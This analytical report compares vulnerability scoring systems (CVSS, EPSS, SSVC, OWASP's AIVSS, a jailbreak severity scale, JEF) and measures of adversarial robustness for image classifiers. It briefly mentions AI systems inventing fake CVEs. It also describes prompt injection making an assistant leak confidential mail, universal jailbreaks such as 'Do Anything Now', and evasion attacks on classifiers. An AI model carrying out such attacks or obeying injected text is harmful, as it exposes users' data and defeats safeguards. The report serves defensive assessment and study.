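The study probably overstates the disagreement in finished scores. The researchers chose metrics they expected to cause trouble, and participants worked alone, whereas an assessment at work usually involves about ten people. Even so, more years of experience with CVSS didn't improve accuracy, though consulting the official documents did. About 30% of participants had never read those documents. Some participants also worked backwards from the score they wanted. One chose a physical attack vector for a minor flaw to make the score come out Low.

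Version 4.0 addresses two of the three troublesome metrics by replacing Scope and adding a Passive value for User Interaction. The study doesn't show whether people now agree more.

Professional scorers disagree too. In June 2026, the NVD reported 71.3% agreement with JetBrains' own scores, and its *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 06/28/2026* (2026) gives 81.9% for GitHub. So the disagreement over EchoLeak's score is not particular to AI. One of the two disputed metrics was Scope, which people score differently for almost every vulnerability.

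### The trouble with arithmetic on ranks

Spring, lead author of the paper on managing AI vulnerabilities, co-wrote a critique of CVSS in 2018. According to Wunder and colleagues, the critique argued that the formula had no empirical or theoretical justification and that companies were misusing severity scores as measures of risk. In 2021 Spring and others added that CVSS ignored context and consequences for human life, for example in medical devices.

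The basic difficulty with the formula is that None, Low and High rank losses without specifying how far apart they are. The version 3.1 formula requires numbers, so its designers chose 0, 0.22 and 0.56. A small change to these numbers can reverse the order of two flaws. Suppose flaw A causes a high loss of confidentiality and nothing else, while flaw B causes low losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. If all their other values match those in the NVD's vector for EchoLeak, A scores 7.5 and B scores 7.3. If Low counted as 0.25 instead of 0.22, B would score 7.6 and overtake A. Both numbers place Low between None and High, so the ranking gives no reason to choose one over the other.

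Version 4.0 partly answers this objection, because experts compared whole vectors to produce its order. But its scores are still positions in a ranking, so a flaw that scores 8 isn't twice as bad as one that scores 4, and an average of several scores has no clear meaning. The final adjustment within each set also averages fractions of steps between ranks. FIRST intends this adjustment to be no larger than the uncertainty in the experts' ranking. That limits the harm, but it also means that a difference of 0.1 between two scores may not reflect any difference the experts could detect.

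CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC* uses tables to convert the groups of metrics directly into a severity band (None, Low, Medium, High or Critical), without calculating a number. The result is the same band that FIRST's calculator gives. CERT/CC argues that people often misread the numbers and set poor priorities as a result, and that many organisations only want the band.

### EPSS and SSVC answer other questions

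A severity score doesn't show which flaws attackers will use, and there are far too many flaws for a security team to treat them all as urgent. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in November that the year's total had passed that mark. A few of those flaws don't exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) describes 55 CVEs from a single source, 54 of which AI had invented, including one with the maximum severity score of 10.

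The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. It updates daily, so the estimate can rise when attackers become interested. It only scores flaws that have a CVE number, which excludes most jailbreaks, and new flaws may not get a score right away. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared scoring systems on 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities, 142 of which had no EPSS score yet.

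EPSS may also overstate the danger of a flaw in a hosted service. In November 2026 EchoLeak's EPSS score was 0.0717, or about a 7% chance of exploitation within a month, higher than for 94% of scored CVEs. But Copilot runs only on Microsoft's servers, and the record lists an official fix. If the fix works, no unpatched copies remain to attack. The score probably reflects EchoLeak's resemblance to other serious flaws, or its publicity, more than any real danger.

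Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a score. An analyst works through a decision tree, answering a few questions such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether attackers can automate its exploitation. The answers lead to an action such as "defer" or "immediate". Suppliers and customers can use different trees because they have different decisions to make.

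SSVC still depends on judgement. According to Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), CISA first recorded EchoLeak's technical impact as partial, then changed it to total within three days. CISA also judged that attackers could automate exploitation of EchoLeak but not of a later injection flaw in Word's version of Copilot, listed by GCVE (2025). The records don't include reasons for either judgement.

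*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) concludes that CVSS, EPSS and SSVC are not interchangeable. It also finds that SSVC distinguished between the sampled vulnerabilities much less than the numerical scores did. Mansour Bahar and Wazan's results have the same problem, with 41 of the 48 attacks in the table marked "immediate".

SSVC is probably the easiest of the three to adapt to AI, because an organisation can change both the questions and the possible actions. A firm could ask whether its assistant reads text from strangers, whether it can send data out, and how often an attack succeeds in testing. Customers can't follow the usual advice to install a patch quickly when the vendor runs the model, so the actions would have to be ones they can take, such as removing a permission or switching off a feature until the vendor fixes the flaw.

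## What do severity scores written for AI add?

Severity scores written for AI add useful context that CVSS leaves out. AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for AI agents, raises a flaw's CVSS score according to how much the agent can do and how closely people supervise it. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which Anthropic drafted with partners after the Fable 5 suspension, rates a jailbreak largely by how much capability an attacker gains from it. Neither comes with evidence that independent scorers would agree.

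### AIVSS: a CVSS score raised for agents

OWASP gives the example of an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and e-mail them to a competitor without human approval. AIVSS therefore starts from the CVSS score and adds an "uplift" for the agent's capabilities.

Version 0.8 accepts only CVSS 4.0 scores, so an analyst could not start from either published score for EchoLeak. OWASP prefers 4.0 because it records damage to other systems separately, and a hijacked agent can damage whatever its tools can reach.

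The assessor rates ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1. The table gives the condition for a full point on each factor, with illustrative ratings for two versions of the mail assistant. One version needs the employee's approval before sending each message, and the other sends messages by itself.

| Factor | Condition for a rating of 1 | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without human sign-off | 0 | 1 |
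| External tools | Has broad, high-authority tools | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Natural language | Ordinary-language prompts directly drive its plans and tools | 1 | 1 |
| Contextual awareness | Acts on broad signals from its surroundings | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Varies a lot in what it does, with weak guardrails | 1 | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Keeps long-term memory between sessions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
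| Dynamic identity | Can take on other roles or cross between customers' accounts | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent interaction | Takes part in complex coordination with other agents | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **4** | **5** |

Two equations turn the total into a score:

Uplift = (10 − *B*) × (*F* / 10) × *T*

AIVSS = (*B* + uplift) × *M*

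*B* is the CVSS base score and *F* is the total of the ten factors. *T*, the threat multiplier, is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M*, the mitigation multiplier, is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones validated under realistic conditions. By default, assessors use 0.97 for *T* and 1.00 for *M*, so a defence lowers the score only if someone shows that it works. The result has one decimal place and falls into the same bands as a CVSS score, from Low to Critical.

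The mail assistant's leak has nearly the same CVSS 4.0 vector as EchoLeak. If the employee's routine request for a summary counts as Passive user interaction, the base score is 7.1. With the default multipliers, the two versions score:

Without approval: 7.1 + (2.9 × 0.5 × 0.97) ≈ 8.5

With approval: 7.1 + (2.9 × 0.4 × 0.97) ≈ 8.2

Both scores are High, and OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within a band as equivalent. An assessor who does this would give the two assistants the same priority, even though an attentive employee would probably have stopped the leak by refusing to send a confidential file to a stranger.

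The assessor can also count the approval step as a mitigation. If the assessor rates it as partial, because employees often approve things without reading them, the score falls from 8.2 to 6.8, which is Medium. The step might also affect the CVSS base score, since approving a message is more active than asking for a summary. AIVSS therefore has three places to record the same safeguard, and the choice between them affects the score more than the autonomy factor does.

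One of the doubtful judgements in CVSS also affects the score. If the assessor decides that asking for a summary does not count as user interaction, the base score is 8.7, and the assistant without approval scores 9.3, which is Critical. AIVSS uses the CVSS base score, so disagreements like this one change its scores too.

### Where the AIVSS weights come from

The ten factors have equal weight. OWASP also publishes a matrix showing which factors matter most for each kind of risk. For tool misuse, they are autonomy, tools and natural language. The equation doesn't use this matrix, so long-term memory adds as much to the score as autonomy does, whatever the attack.

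OWASP gives reasons for its multipliers, but no measurements. It sets the threat multiplier for a proof of concept at 0.97, almost as high as for a real attack, because anyone can reuse a prompt injection written in plain language, and because AI can turn a description of a flaw into a working exploit. Those reasons are reasonable, but the second makes the 0.50 multiplier for theoretical flaws look low, since a flaw that someone has only described may not stay theoretical for long.

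The lowest mitigation multiplier is 0.67 because the designers judged that no defence can remove all the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. They chose the figure by consensus. OWASP calls it a provisional anchor and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work.

The multiplier also applies to the whole score, not just the uplift, so a strongly mitigated flaw can never score above 6.7, which is Medium. OWASP's own example of tool misuse has a CVSS score of 9.4 and an AIVSS score of 9.9, but strong mitigation would reduce the AIVSS score to 6.6. This is hard to reconcile with OWASP's description of the CVSS score as a "baseline risk floor".

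OWASP warns that its severity scores are ranks, so the step from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same difference in harm as the step from 9 to 10. It tells assessors not to average scores across findings and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal. But its equation adds ten ranked ratings and multiplies the total by the difference between a ranked score and 10. It is unclear why arithmetic is valid for those ratings if it isn't valid for the final scores.

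The advice to rely on severity bands also has problems. OWASP treats 6.8 and 7.2 as meaningfully different because they fall in different bands, but treats 7.0 and 8.9 as the same because they fall in one. It took the band boundaries from CVSS for consistency, yet warns that its scores and CVSS scores are not directly comparable.

A little algebra brings out another property of the formula. Write *k* for (*F* / 10) × *T*. With no mitigation, the score is:

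AIVSS = (1 − *k*) × *B* + *k* × 10

This is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10. An agent with a factor total of 7.5 and the default threat multiplier has a *k* of about 0.73, so a one-point difference between two CVSS scores shrinks to 0.27. In OWASP's ten worked examples, the CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, with three Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. The AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High.

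The uplift hardly changes the order of OWASP's ten examples, although OWASP expects it to change the order in which teams fix things, sometimes greatly. Only cascading failures, which rises from 7.1 to 9.4, and identity impersonation, which rises from 7.4 to 9.3, swap places. A security team with these ten problems would find the CVSS scores more useful for deciding where to start.

The formula also raises scores most when the technical flaw is least severe. OWASP describes a "force multiplier", but a true multiplier would leave a score of zero at zero. In that same agent, a finding with a CVSS score of 0 would get an AIVSS score of 7.3, or High. That might occasionally be right, as with a jailbreak whose harm CVSS can't measure, but a harmless quirk would get the same score.

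AIVSS helps engineers choose what to fix. When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory rather than focusing on the technical flaw. This advice suits prompt injection, which has no complete patch. OWASP is also developing a version of SSVC for agents, with decision trees that could turn severity bands into specific actions.

One gap in CVSS remains because the non-determinism factor reflects variation in an agent's behaviour, not how often an attack succeeds, and can only raise the score.

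### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

AIVSS is little help in a dispute like the one over Fable 5, because it has no measure of capability gain. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale puts capability gain first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the draft as explicitly modelled on CVSS, but CJS scores a technique for getting hacking help from a model, whereas CVSS scores a flaw in a product.

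Anthropic rates a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top rating, 4, is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability gets 0.
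- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0.

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, and ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. One jailbreak might produce exploits that impress experts but require a very skilled prompter, while another might work for anyone who pastes it in but produce only beginner-level material.

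Reliability affects the severity score indirectly. If a jailbroken model produces many outputs and only a few work, Anthropic lowers the rating for capability gain, because the attacker still needs expertise to pick out the ones that work.

Adding the four ratings gives a level from CJS-0 (Informational) through CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium) and CJS-3 (High) to CJS-4 (Critical). *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a harmless SQL injection example like those in common tutorials is CJS-0.

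Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, which gives some justification for adding the ratings. Suppose the expected harm *H* from a jailbreak is roughly the product of its gain *g*, breadth *b*, ease of use *e* and the chance *d* that attackers obtain it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log *H* = log *g* + log *b* + log *e* + log *d*

Adding points is correct if a point on every axis represents the same multiple of harm. Anthropic has not shown that it does, and calls the scale logarithmic only "in spirit". Still, a logarithmic scale is a clearer reason for adding ratings than the one OWASP gives for AIVSS.

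The product also helps explain the special rule for capability gain. If an attacker gains nothing, the harm is zero no matter how broad, easy or public the technique is, but adding the scores could still give a high total. Anthropic therefore stops scoring when capability gain is zero and classes the finding as CJS-0.

An early jailbreak of ChatGPT called "Do Anything Now" shows the rule's effect. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, it was universal, because users could add the same text to almost any forbidden request and get an answer. It was also public and easy to use. But the early ChatGPT was poor at hacking, so the jailbreak would probably have given attackers little that they couldn't get from a search engine, and it could have been rated CJS-0.

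Anthropic's breadth axis counts only hacking tasks, so a universal jailbreak would get no extra points for also working in an unrelated field, such as unlocking advice on chemical weapons. Anthropic also excludes tricks that reveal a model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), since it publishes those instructions itself, but OWASP includes system prompt exposure in its Top 10 for language-model applications.

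The rule for zero gain is slightly at odds with Anthropic's rules for Fable 5, whose classifiers should always block help with ransomware and other malware, whether or not the same help is available elsewhere. If someone got Fable 5 to write ransomware no better than what criminals already have, the safeguard would have failed at one of its main jobs. The finding could still be rated CJS-0, because the scale measures how much the attacker gained from the failure rather than how badly the safeguard failed.

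Another rule allows judgement to raise a level but never to lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising one:

- The model has produced something dangerous enough to need a response in itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software. This applies even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable.
- No fix is likely soon, because the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model.
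- The jailbreak combines with other unfixed findings to create a materially worse risk.

This one-way rule stops a developer from calculating an embarrassing level and then arguing for a lower one. A developer could still get a lower level by rating the axes lower at the start. Capability gain gives the most scope for this, because a zero there ends the scoring. It is unclear whether judgement can raise a finding that the zero rule has already classed as informational.

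### The same behaviour at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability made public in December 2021 in the Java logging library Log4j. An enormous number of servers used the library, and an attacker could run code on a server just by getting it to log a specially written line of text.

Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell when no other tool or model can. An attacker with this jailbreak would have had a secret way into servers all over the world, so the capability gain is large. If the jailbreak could find nothing else, its breadth would be 0, which would lower the total. An assessor could then use judgement to raise the level, because the vulnerability is severe enough to need a response by itself.

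Now suppose somebody jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds Log4Shell in the same code. Every vulnerability scanner already detects the flaw, so the attacker's capability gain is zero. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the tools available to everyone else have improved.

Log4Shell's CVSS base score has stayed at 10.0, and an unpatched server is as exposed as ever. Severity scores for software and AI serve different purposes, because the server's owner needs to know how bad the flaw is, while a model's developer needs to know whether blocking a jailbreak would deprive attackers of anything.

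Anthropic makes the same distinction when deciding what Fable 5 should refuse. It tries to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. It considers searches for easier ones fairly low-risk, but still blocks many of them as a safety margin. As rival models improve, more of what Fable 5 can find becomes lower-risk, which changes both how severe a jailbreak is and what the safeguard should block.

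### The Frontier Model Forum's system and JEF

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS and names three criteria: capability gains, scope, and how easy the jailbreak is to deploy. These closely match the first three of Anthropic's axes.

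Ferreira's list doesn't include discoverability, though a list that short is weak evidence that the Forum dropped it. If the Forum did drop it, the severity level would depend only on what a jailbreak does once someone has it. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that a researcher has reported in confidence becomes more severe when somebody publishes it, even if the model hasn't changed. That makes sense for deciding what to fix today, but a low level may then depend on the technique staying secret, and an attacker who finds it independently won't announce it.

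Another scheme, the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF), comes from 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for rewarding people who report flaws in generative AI. JEF scores a jailbreak technique on the number of vendors and models it works on, the number of forbidden subjects it works for, and the quality of the answers. JEF does not measure capability gain, so a technique that extracts freely available information from every major chatbot could score high under JEF and be rated CJS-0.

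JEF counts the number of models a technique defeats, which Anthropic's breadth axis omits. Breadth in the CJS scale means the range of hacking tasks, so a technique that defeats five companies' models gets no more credit than one that defeats a single model. The number of models affected matters more to a body coordinating disclosure, because it determines how many developers to warn, than to a developer with one model to fix.

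### Who does the grading

One objection to the CJS scale is that developers would be grading failures of their own products, and a high grade could bring government action. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complained that developers already grade such failures by unpublished rules. A published scale partly answers this complaint, because a researcher who disagrees with a grade can argue about a specific axis.

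Outsiders can also check the most important rating, because anyone with access to other companies' models could repeat the comparison that Anthropic ran on Amazon's jailbreak. Discoverability is harder for them to check, since the developer may be the only one who knows how many people have reported the same jailbreak.

AIVSS has the same problem, though less visibly. Under OWASP's procedure, an organisation's own security lead scores the agent using technical details from its developers. The scores help a committee decide how much review the agent needs before release, so a team in a hurry has a reason to prefer low ones. An outside buyer could not easily score the agent instead, because rating opacity or persistence requires knowledge of its logs and memory. Giving no credit by default for unproven mitigations is a sensible safeguard against unjustifiably low scores. The CJS draft has no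 comparable default for capability gain, such as assuming a high rating until someone has run the comparison.

Moving the scale to the Frontier Model Forum divides control among several companies. Because they compete, each would have reason to object if a rival graded jailbreaks of its own models too leniently. But they would all benefit from a scale on which most jailbreaks score low, so the move isn't a substitute for the independent graders that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want.

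### The moving baseline

A harder objection is that capability gain depends on what everyone else has released. The Forum's members had already faced this problem when deciding how much risk a new model may add. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) contrasts static baselines with dynamic ones, which compare a model with whatever else is currently available. Static baselines are consistent and clear, but could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Dynamic baselines reflect current conditions, but may allow "risk creep", a gradual rise in danger that no single assessment detects. The Forum did not choose between them.

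As a hypothetical example of risk creep, suppose each new model, once jailbroken, can complete 10% more hacking tasks than the best model already available. Each jailbreak would get a low rating for capability gain because 10% is a small increase. After eight such releases, the newest jailbroken model could complete more than twice as many tasks as the best model available at the start (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), but no one would have recorded a serious jailbreak.

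The CJS scale is open to a related problem. Anthropic's baseline includes comparable publicly deployed resources, which could include another company's model. Suppose two companies' models have equally dangerous jailbreaks, both widely known. Each company could truthfully say that its jailbreak gives attackers nothing they couldn't get from the other model, so both jailbreaks would be rated CJS-0. Fixing only one would achieve little, but fixing both would take the capability away from attackers. A developer with poor safeguards could therefore lower the severity scores of other developers' jailbreaks.

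The main reply is that a fixed baseline would soon produce absurd results. If assessors still compared models with the tools available in November 2021, any model that could recognise Log4Shell would count as a grave danger, and developers would have to block a check that every defender needs to run. Severity scores are meant to help people decide what to do. Blocking something that attackers can easily get elsewhere does little good and makes the model less useful for defence.

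That reply is convincing for a developer choosing which jailbreak to fix this week, but much less so for a government tracking whether AI as a whole is becoming more dangerous. The two could use different baselines. A developer could report both the current capability gain and the gain over a fixed set of tools from, say, the start of the year, with the date and list of tools for each. Readers could then see when a level had fallen because rivals had caught up rather than because a safeguard had improved. For jailbreaks that work on several models, the natural baseline is a world where every affected developer has fixed the problem.

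### Would two scorers agree?

Neither OWASP nor Anthropic reports having given the same findings to independent scorers and compared the results. Such a test would be useful because many professionals in the CVSS study by Wunder and colleagues changed their ratings when they scored the same flaws again nine months later.

OWASP's worked examples suggest where people would disagree. In one, an attacker slowly shifts an assistant's goals through conversation. OWASP gives the assistant a full point for self-modification because it "updates its own goal state". Under OWASP's definitions, though, a full point requires an agent that can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code. An agent that can only change its instructions gets half a point. With half a point, the score would fall from 7.1 to 6.7, and the band from High to Medium.

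The same example rates user interaction as active because the attacker has to converse with the assistant. But the attacker doesn't count as a user under that CVSS metric, so correcting the rating would raise the CVSS score and therefore the AIVSS score.

It is also unclear whether an assessor should rate the agent or the flaw. OWASP's definitions describe the agent, but its examples often rate only what matters to the attack. In an example about missing logs, the agent gets 0 for both natural language and contextual awareness because the fault is in ordinary code. An assessor who rated the agent might give it a full point for each, which would raise the score from 8.3 to 9.2 and the rating from High to Critical.

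Disagreements over the factors change the AIVSS score most when the CVSS score is low. If two assessors' factor totals differ by 2, their AIVSS scores will differ by about 1.5 points for a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1, but by only about 0.1 for one with a score of 9.4. Raw agreement would therefore probably be high for flaws that were already critical. It could also be high because most findings fall in the same band, as in OWASP's examples. A fair test would need plenty of minor flaws and a measure that allows for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa.

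The CJS scale has fewer ratings to disagree about, but the difference between no capability gain and a small one can matter more than any other, because a zero for capability gain cancels the other three axes. The Fable 5 dispute was over this difference. Anthropic would presumably reply that capability gain is a question of fact, which people can settle by trying the same task with other tools.

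Comparing a model with other tools has a real advantage over rating something like opacity by eye, but the result depends on how people run the comparison. Testers who give up on a rival model after three attempts may conclude that it can't do a task, even though a more persistent attacker would get it to. Testing with known vulnerabilities can lead them to overestimate a model instead. A model trained on hundreds of articles about Log4Shell may recognise it at once but still be unable to find an equally subtle flaw that nobody has written about. Two honest teams could rate the same jailbreak differently unless they first agreed on the tasks, the tools to compare and the number of attempts.

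## How is the susceptibility of a classifier measured?

Researchers who study evasion attacks on image classifiers have made their results easier to compare by agreeing on which images to use, how much an attacker may change them and which attacks to run. Their main measure, robust accuracy, is unusually exact but covers a narrow class of attacks. Poisoning, membership inference and model extraction need their own measures, and attempts to combine all these measures into one number have so far been unconvincing.

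### The allowed alteration

A digital colour picture is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, running from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so that one step is 1/255. They then choose a way to measure the distance between the original picture and the altered one, and set a limit on it. Three distances are common:

- **L∞** is the largest change to any single number. With a limit of 8/255, the attacker may change every number in the picture, but none by more than 8 steps.
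- **L2** is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one number by 255 steps, 100 numbers by about 25 steps, or 1,000 numbers by about 8.
- **L0** counts the pixels that change, however much each one changes.

An alteration can be within one limit and far outside another. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers. Changing all of them by 8 steps gives an L2 distance of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 limit of 0.5 for these pictures. Changing a single number by 127 steps stays within that L2 limit but exceeds the L∞ limit.

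*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed alteration. It can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because leaving the input unchanged is one of the allowed alterations. The limit on the size of alterations is supposed to be small enough that the right label never changes.

A related measure, the minimum alteration, is the size of the smallest change to an input that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. An input counts towards robust accuracy if its minimum alteration is larger than the limit. A published robust accuracy is therefore one point on a curve of robust accuracy against the limit. If the minimum alteration were exactly 9 steps for every input, robust accuracy would be 100% with a limit of 8 steps and 0% with a limit of 10.

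### What attacks and proofs can establish

A picture with 3,072 numbers has too many allowed alterations to try them all. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

Researchers can instead attack the classifier by searching for an alteration that makes it misclassify a given input. If the search succeeds, the input is not robust, but if it fails, the input may be robust or the attack may have been too weak. An attack therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that bound.

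A robustness proof calculates, usually with some approximation, what the network could output for any alteration within the limit. If the right label scores highest in every case, the input is certainly robust. If the proof fails, the input may still be robust, because the approximation may have been too crude. The share of inputs with a proof is therefore a lower bound on the share that are robust.

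Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90 of 100 pictures. An attack finds a harmful alteration for 30 of the 90, so robust accuracy is at most 60%. Proofs rule out a harmful alteration for 45 of the other 60, so robust accuracy is at least 45%. The attack failed on the remaining 15 pictures, but nobody has proved them safe. If a stronger attack succeeds on 5 of those, the upper bound falls to 55%.

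The two bounds can be very close. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, lists a small CIFAR-10 network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, a difference of only 40 of the 10,000 test pictures. But the network's developers trained it to make its robustness easy to prove, and its ordinary accuracy is just 44.73%. For networks not trained this way, proofs often greatly underestimate robustness.

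### Certification by adding noise

In 2019, most proof methods could not handle large networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) improved a method that avoids this problem. Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one. To label a picture, the new classifier adds different random noise to each of many copies, uses the original classifier to label each copy, and returns the most common label. The noise has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation *s*.

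Let *p*A be the probability that the original classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, A, and *p*B the probability of the runner-up, B. The smoothed classifier's answer cannot change under any alteration with an L2 size below

*R* = (*s*/2)(*z*(*p*A) − *z*(*p*B))

Here *z* is the inverse normal function. A standard normal variable falls below *z*(*p*) with probability *p*, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is about 1.28.

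The formula can be derived by treating the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the picture. An attacker who alters the picture by a distance *d* moves the whole cloud by *d*. Some copies may then cross into regions where the original classifier gives a different label. Cohen and colleagues prove that label A loses the largest share of the copies when the region labelled A has a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of movement.

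For A to have probability *p*A at the start, that boundary must lie at a distance of *s* × *z*(*p*A) from the picture. Moving the cloud towards it by *d* reduces A's probability to Φ(*z*(*p*A) − *d*/*s*), where Φ is the normal distribution function, the reverse of *z*. By the same reasoning, B's probability can rise to Φ(*z*(*p*B) + *d*/*s*) at most. Label A is certain to stay ahead as long as

*z*(*p*A) − *d*/*s* > *z*(*p*B) + *d*/*s*

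Solving for *d* gives *d* < *R*. If *s* is 0.5, *p*A is 0.9 and *p*B is 0.1, then *R* is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The guarantee holds for an original classifier of any size or design, and against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Nobody could certify a larger radius knowing only *p*A and *p*B.

The guarantee, however, is only that the answer won't change, and the answer may be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which counts only inputs that are classified correctly and have a large enough radius. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a firm that keeps using the original gets no protection.

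A tester has to estimate the probabilities from samples, which limits the radius that can be certified. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get label A, the tester can be 99.9% confident that *p*A is at least 0.993. With *s* at 0.5, that certifies a radius of about 1.2. Certifying 1.9 would take about 100,000 noisy copies of the same picture, all labelled A.

An L2 radius also covers only some of the changes an attacker might make. A radius of 0.64 allows a change of 163 steps to one number, but only about 3 steps each if the attacker changes every number in a CIFAR-10 picture, so it doesn't cover everything within the L∞ limit of 8 steps. A sticker or a slight rotation can easily change a picture by much more than 0.64. Researchers have extended smoothing to regions of other shapes, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), but they have also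 published negative results about the method.

More noise gives a larger radius but makes pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at a radius of 0.5, with a classifier whose ordinary accuracy was 67%. At a radius of 3.0 they certified 12%, with a classifier whose ordinary accuracy was 44%.

### CLEVER, an estimate that needs no attack

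*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a score called CLEVER that does not depend on a particular attack and works for any neural-network classifier. It estimates the smallest alteration that can change the network's answer from how steeply the output changes near an input. Suppose the network scores the right label 6 points above the runner-up, and an alteration can shrink that lead by at most 3 points per unit of distance. Then no alteration smaller than 2 units can change the answer.

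The steepest possible change is hard to find, so CLEVER measures the slope at many random points around the input and estimates the maximum using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as record floods. In the paper's experiments, the scores agreed well with the size of the alterations needed for attacks to succeed.

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that an estimate of a bound is not a bound. The paper's counterexample is an easily fooled network with an added step that rounds the input. A graph of the rounding looks like a staircase, flat almost everywhere with sudden jumps. Random samples land on the flat parts, so CLEVER measures a slope of zero and rates the network as extremely robust, although it is about as easy to fool as before.

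CLEVER's theory excludes functions with sudden jumps, but Goodfellow showed that CLEVER can still fail when each jump is replaced with a short, steep ramp. The ramps satisfy the theory, but random samples will almost never land on them. Because computers round numbers, the same failure can also happen by accident, and the user gets a good score with no warning.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that CLEVER uses the network's scores from before the final stage, and so avoids a common kind of accidental rounding that occurs there. It added that, with a large number of random samples, some would probably fall outside a region where the slope is hidden. It treated deliberate rounding steps as a separate problem. The reply makes accidental failures seem less likely, but Goodfellow's main objection still holds, because a sample can always miss the steepest place. CLEVER may be useful for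 comparing similar networks, but a high score is weak evidence that a network is secure.

### RobustBench and the leading scores

RobustBench went back to attacks, and tried to make them strong and uniform. Its standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in order, each on the inputs that survived the ones before:

1. The first follows the network's gradient, the direction in which its error grows fastest, and adjusts its own step size.
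2. The second does the same with a different measure of error, based on the gap between the leading labels.
3. The third looks for the smallest alteration that produces a chosen wrong label.
4. The fourth tries changes and looks only at the outputs, so it still works when gradients are useless.

Developers do not have to tune these attacks, so they cannot make a test too weak by tuning them badly. RobustBench also bars classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimization problem each time they label an input. Such designs often stop standard attacks without making the classifier much more robust. The ban on randomness also excludes smoothed classifiers that sample noise, even though smoothing can provide proofs of robustness.

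Some defences have looked strong only until someone designed an attack for them, so RobustBench publishes the lowest robust accuracy from any credible attack beside the AutoAttack figure. For most of the listed models the two are the same or differ by a few hundredths of a point, but they differ more for unusual designs. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an operation that developers can add to a trained network, and reports that it raised the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% to 75.28%. A stronger attack, adapted to the operation, reduced the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the same network's score without the operation. Both scores are upper bounds, so the operation may still help a little, but there is no longer good evidence that it does.

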